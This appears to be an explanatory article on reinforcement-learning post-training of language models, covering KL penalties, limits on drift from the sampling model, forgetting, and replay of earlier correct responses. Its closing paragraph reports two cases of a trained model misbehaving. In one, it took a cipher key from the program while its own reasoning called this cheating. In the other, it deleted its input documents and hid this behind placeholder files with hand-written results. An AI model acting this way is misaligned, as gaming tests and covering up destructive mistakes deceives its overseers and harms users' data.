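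DeepSeek kept the penalty in *DeepSeek-V3.2* and varied its strength by domain. It found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in domains such as mathematics. The model also trained on general tasks, where another model graded responses against criteria written for each prompt. Those rewards are easier to exploit than an answer key, so a stronger penalty would make sense there, but DeepSeek does not report the strength it used in each domain.

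DeepSeek also combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in one RL stage, because models often forget earlier skills when trained on these one after another. Continuing to reward an ability protects it directly, but this only works for abilities that the developer has thought to reward.

| Recipe | Penalty toward a fixed reference | Limit on distance from the sampling model |
|---|---|---|
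| DAPO | None | Clips probability ratios |
| GLM-5 | None | Masks tokens that have moved too far |
| Kimi K3 | None | Masks tokens outside a range of log ratios |
| Tmax | None | Masks tokens whose probability has changed by more than 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Varies by domain | Clips ratios and masks some failed responses |

### Staying close to the sampling model

All five recipes limit how far the policy can move from the model that generated its training samples. An RL update assumes that the samples are typical of the current policy. In practice, the samples may come from a version several updates old, and the generation software can give slightly different probabilities from the training software. The mismatch matters more in long tasks. According to Lambert, the Tmax runs were stable when tasks took fewer than 5 turns and became less stable when they took more than 10. He thinks drift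 from the sampling model now causes more trouble in such training than drift from the initial model.

PPO limits the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when sampled. This ratio can exaggerate small changes in the probability of rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, which is outside PPO's usual 20% limit, although the probability has changed by less than 0.001. If another token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, which is within the limit, although the probability has changed by 0.15.

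DPPO, the algorithm Ivison and colleagues used, measures the difference between the two probabilities. With their threshold of 0.1, it would keep the rare token in the update and leave out the common one.

A limit of this kind does not tie the policy to human data, because the sampling model keeps changing too. A token's probability could rise from 0.05 to 0.95 in nine steps of 0.1, with a new sampling model after each step, without any step exceeding the threshold. Like a penalty toward a moving average, the limit only affects how fast the policy changes.

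*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a KL penalty can still be essential for stability when there is no pretrained model to stay close to. Its controlled experiments used networks trained from scratch with GRPO and a KL penalty toward the version that had generated the samples. When the reward was sparse, removing the penalty made the error rise during training instead of fall. The networks had no pretrained abilities to preserve, so the penalty must have helped in another way.

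Some of the benefit of a conventional KL penalty may have the same source. For example, Shah and colleagues found that a small penalty prevented instability when the samples were out of date. Limiting distance from the sampling model might have solved that problem more directly, but it would not replace the fixed reference as protection against forgetting.

### Why RL may stay close to its starting point

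When β is zero, the objective does not depend on the base model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as "opening the door to catastrophic forgetting". If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, all policies that are always correct have the same expected reward, however much they differ from the base model in other ways.

But training starts from a particular model, and that model's samples affect which of those policies training reaches. Suppose the reference model gives probability 0.3 to one correct response, A, 0.1 to another, B, and the remaining 0.6 to wrong responses. A simple form of on-policy training samples from the model, discards the wrong responses and imitates the rest, which keeps A three times as common as B. Supervised training on someone else's answers could instead put all the probability on B.

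| Policy | A | B | Wrong | KL(policy, reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Imitates its own correct samples | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Imitates demonstrations of A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Imitates demonstrations of B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

In this example, every policy that is always correct has a divergence of at least 0.92 nats. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove more generally in *RL's Razor* that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful policy with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the starting model.

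The proof describes an idealised process that alternates between selecting correct samples and fitting the policy to them, and ordinary gradient steps can behave differently. If each response in the example has its own adjustable score, exact policy-gradient steps favour A because it starts out more common. By the time the policy is correct 99% of the time, it gives A about 95% and B about 4%, yet its KL divergence is about 1.02 nats, still close to the minimum. A policy can therefore lose variety even when its KL divergence is small, which fits with the proof in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that RL tends to concentrate on one strategy per problem.

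In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained it with either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty, trying many settings for each. They then tested the trained models on common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and coding. As accuracy on the new task rose, GRPO left the average score on these tests almost unchanged, whereas SFT lowered it substantially. The difference was largest when the new task was mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same pattern when it learned to pick up a can.

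Training only on the policy's own correct responses caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, so RL's advantage did not depend on learning from wrong answers. An off-policy method that used both good and bad examples behaved more like SFT.

SFT can do even better than RL if its examples are close enough to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues showed this in a toy task where they could calculate the correct labels with the smallest divergence from the starting network. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. In the same task, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL itself, so the resulting distribution mattered more than the algorithm that produced it.

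### How well divergence predicts forgetting

The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes also comes from that toy task. A small network first learned to classify images of digits and clothing. It then trained only on whether digits were odd or even, while the researchers measured how much it forgot about clothing. The forward KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL and only 34 to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. For the language models, forward KL explained 71%, which is still a strong relationship.

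Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and tested each model on the tasks it had not been trained on. The correlation between forward KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27, compared with the earlier R² of 0.71.

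Part of the difference may come from combining tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT on instruction-following produced a divergence of 61 and lowered scores on other tasks by 26 points, while GRPO on arithmetic puzzles produced a divergence of 71 and did not lower them. Comparing divergences between tasks can be misleading, because the same number may reflect very different changes. But even within one task, more divergence did not always mean more forgetting. On general knowledge, SFT on another model's answers produced more divergence than SFT on the model's own earlier answers (48 versus 39) but less forgetting (29 points versus 35).

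Both papers report that on-policy training causes less forgetting. The next table shows results from *Retaining by Doing*. "Gain" is the improvement on the training task, and "loss" is the average drop in score on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss means the other scores improved on average.

| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
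| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05, so Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison without it. The balance between gain and loss was similar in every case except Llama models trained on instruction-following. This is good evidence that something other than the penalty prevented most of the forgetting.

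They also found that the data don't have to be completely on-policy. SFT on samples that the model wrote at the start of each pass through the training prompts caused little or no forgetting and still reached about the accuracy of ordinary SFT. However, SFT on samples from the initial model alone caused severe forgetting. A developer could therefore get much of the protection without generating new samples at every step.

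On-policy training can also cause forgetting. In the bell-curve simulation from *Retaining by Doing*, RL began to forget the old peak when the new task was further from the starting policy. InstructGPT lost reading and translation ability during on-policy PPO, even with a KL penalty. Its reward came from a learned model and covered a wide range of customer prompts, so it may have moved the policy in ways that a narrow task with checkable answers does not.

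### Forgetting on the training tasks

*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* measure what a model forgets about tasks it is not training on. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (November 2026) show that RL can also make a model forget how to solve problems like those it is still training on. They call this endogenous forgetting because the policy's own changes cause it, while the set of training problems stays fixed.

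With GRPO, a problem affects the update only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If the policy makes eight attempts at a problem it solves 50% of the time, the chance of a mixed result is 99%. At a success rate of 99%, the chance is only 8%, so the problem rarely affects training, and updates from other problems can erode the model's ability to solve it. The chance is also 8% at a success rate of 1%, so a skill that has almost disappeared is hard to recover. The mix of problems that affect the update therefore changes during training, even when the problem set is fixed.

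To measure the effect, the researchers track the success rate on each test problem through training:

- attained gain is the highest success rate so far minus the initial one;
- unrecovered loss is the highest success rate so far minus the current one.

If the success rate rises from 10% to 70% and then falls to 40%, the attained gain is 60 points and the unrecovered loss is 30. The net improvement of 30 points doesn't show that the model lost half of what it gained. Random variation can exaggerate both measures, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. The researchers developed a more conservative estimate that uses half of the samples to choose the best checkpoint and the other half to score it.

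They then separated the effect of changing data from the rest of RL. They saved the responses that GRPO had reinforced during a run and used supervised learning to train two copies of the original model on them, one in the order RL had produced them and the other in random order.

| Task and model | Order | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Final accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 15.6 | 7.9 | 23.2 | 51.9 |
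| | Shuffled | 14.0 | 3.6 | 26.0 | 59.4 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 41.8 | 12.4 | 53.2 | 71.2 |
| | Shuffled | 37.5 | 4.3 | 57.0 | 77.6 |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 54.0 | 9.5 | 51.0 | 79.6 |
| | Shuffled | 48.6 | 7.2 | 47.9 | 79.2 |

The original order produced more forgetting than shuffling in all six combinations of task and model, but also more attained gain. Shuffling gave better final accuracy in four of the six. The same pattern appeared when the researchers put back the responses to problems the policy had solved on every attempt, so mastered problems dropping out of training can't be the only cause. The responses themselves also change as the policy moves from one way of solving a problem to another.

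This experiment is strong evidence that the order matters, because the two models trained on the same responses. Developers can't apply this result directly, though, because an RL run can't shuffle in responses that the policy has not yet written.

### Replaying successes or keeping a KL penalty

A run can instead replay the model's own correct responses from earlier in training. Shen and colleagues stored these responses and added a supervised loss on them to the GRPO loss, with a weight of 0.1. They replayed a problem more often if the policy had recently done badly on it, but made it less likely to be selected for a while after each replay. In the next table, "before" means before RL.

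| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, replay | Pass@64, before | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 | 59.6 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 |
| Letter-for-digit sums, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 | 58.6 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 |

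In mathematics and coding, GRPO made the model's first attempt more likely to succeed, but the model could no longer solve some problems that the original could solve within 64 attempts. Replay prevented most of this loss, usually with similar or better accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, replay cut the unrecovered loss from 17.5 points to 4.5.

Forgetting can also stop progress. On the sums, GRPO almost stopped improving within 150 steps, and the share of training problems with mixed results quickly fell to zero. Replay brought back solutions that the policy had stopped generating, so RL could reinforce them again.

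In most of these runs, each batch included half as many stored responses as new ones. Replay therefore needed more training computation per step but no extra text generation. The additional training on correct answers may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

The researchers also compared replay with KL penalties of β = 0.001 and β = 0.01. On mathematics, both penalties limited how much the policy learned, and the policy still forgot more than with replay. Neither penalty matched replay's final accuracy or pass@64. On coding, the stronger penalty preserved most of the original pass@64 but sharply reduced the attained gain. Within 64 attempts, the original model could already solve nearly every coding problem that any trained model could, so a policy kept close to it could still solve most of them.

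In mathematics training, GRPO collapsed at the higher learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶. A KL penalty did not reliably prevent the collapse, but with replay, training stayed stable and the model kept improving.

A frozen reference can't protect a skill that the policy learned after the reference was made. Suppose the reference solves a problem 1% of the time and RL raises the policy's success rate to 80%. The reverse KL divergence for that problem is then at least 3.19 nats. If the policy later falls back to 10%, the minimum drops to 0.14 nats, so forgetting the skill has reduced the penalty.

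With β = 0.01, the difference is worth only about 0.03 in reward, much less than the 0.7 lost by solving the problem less often. But if every attempt in a group succeeds, GRPO's reward term has no effect on that problem. A KL term in the loss is then the only term that changes the policy on that problem, and it pulls the policy back toward the reference's 1%.

Replacing the reference with a newer checkpoint would protect the new skill, but the penalty would no longer protect abilities the checkpoint had already lost. Replay can keep successes from every stage of training, because its supervised loss penalises the policy for becoming less likely to produce any of them.

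Replay of this kind is only weakly connected to human data. The earliest replayed responses come from a model close to the pretrained one, but later ones come from a policy that further training has changed. Replay also depends on the verifier, because it helps preserve any wrong answer that passes the check. In a loop that rewards the majority answer, replay could keep the model from correcting an early mistake.

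### Where the evidence runs out

The experiments that explain why RL forgets less all used small models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters in *RL's Razor* and at most 8 billion in the other two papers. Larger models may have more room to store new skills without damaging old ones, but their developers also train them for much longer. Chen and colleagues trained for two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, whereas DeepSeek's post-training of V3.2 cost more than a tenth as much as its pretraining. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 show that RL without the penalty works at a large scale, but Lambert doesn't compare them with the same models trained with the penalty.

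The evidence also comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers, and a check can be much weaker than it appears. Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to review their original terminal tasks, and it flagged 76% as having tests too weak to ensure a correct solution. Repairing the tasks raised the trained model's Terminal-Bench score from 27.3% to 29.6%. Essays, advice and conversation often have no comparable test to repair, so the first half of the argument against anchors doesn't apply to them.

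Tests of forgetting can only detect losses in the abilities they cover. *Retaining by Doing* tested more abilities than most such work, including two safety datasets and a test of conversation. But its main results average the safety scores with scores on unrelated tasks, so a drop in one safety score could be hard to see. DeepSeek-R1's language mixing shows that a reward for correct answers can fail to preserve other qualities.

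The model that Ivison and colleagues trained raises a similar concern. In one test, it was supposed to recover a cipher's key by analysing encrypted messages, but it imported the key from the program instead. Its written reasoning described the solution as cheating and in need of fixing, but the model submitted the answer anyway. In another test, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero, so the benchmark counted them as ordinary failures. Ivison and colleagues found these cases in a light manual check and did not report how often the model behaved this way before RL.
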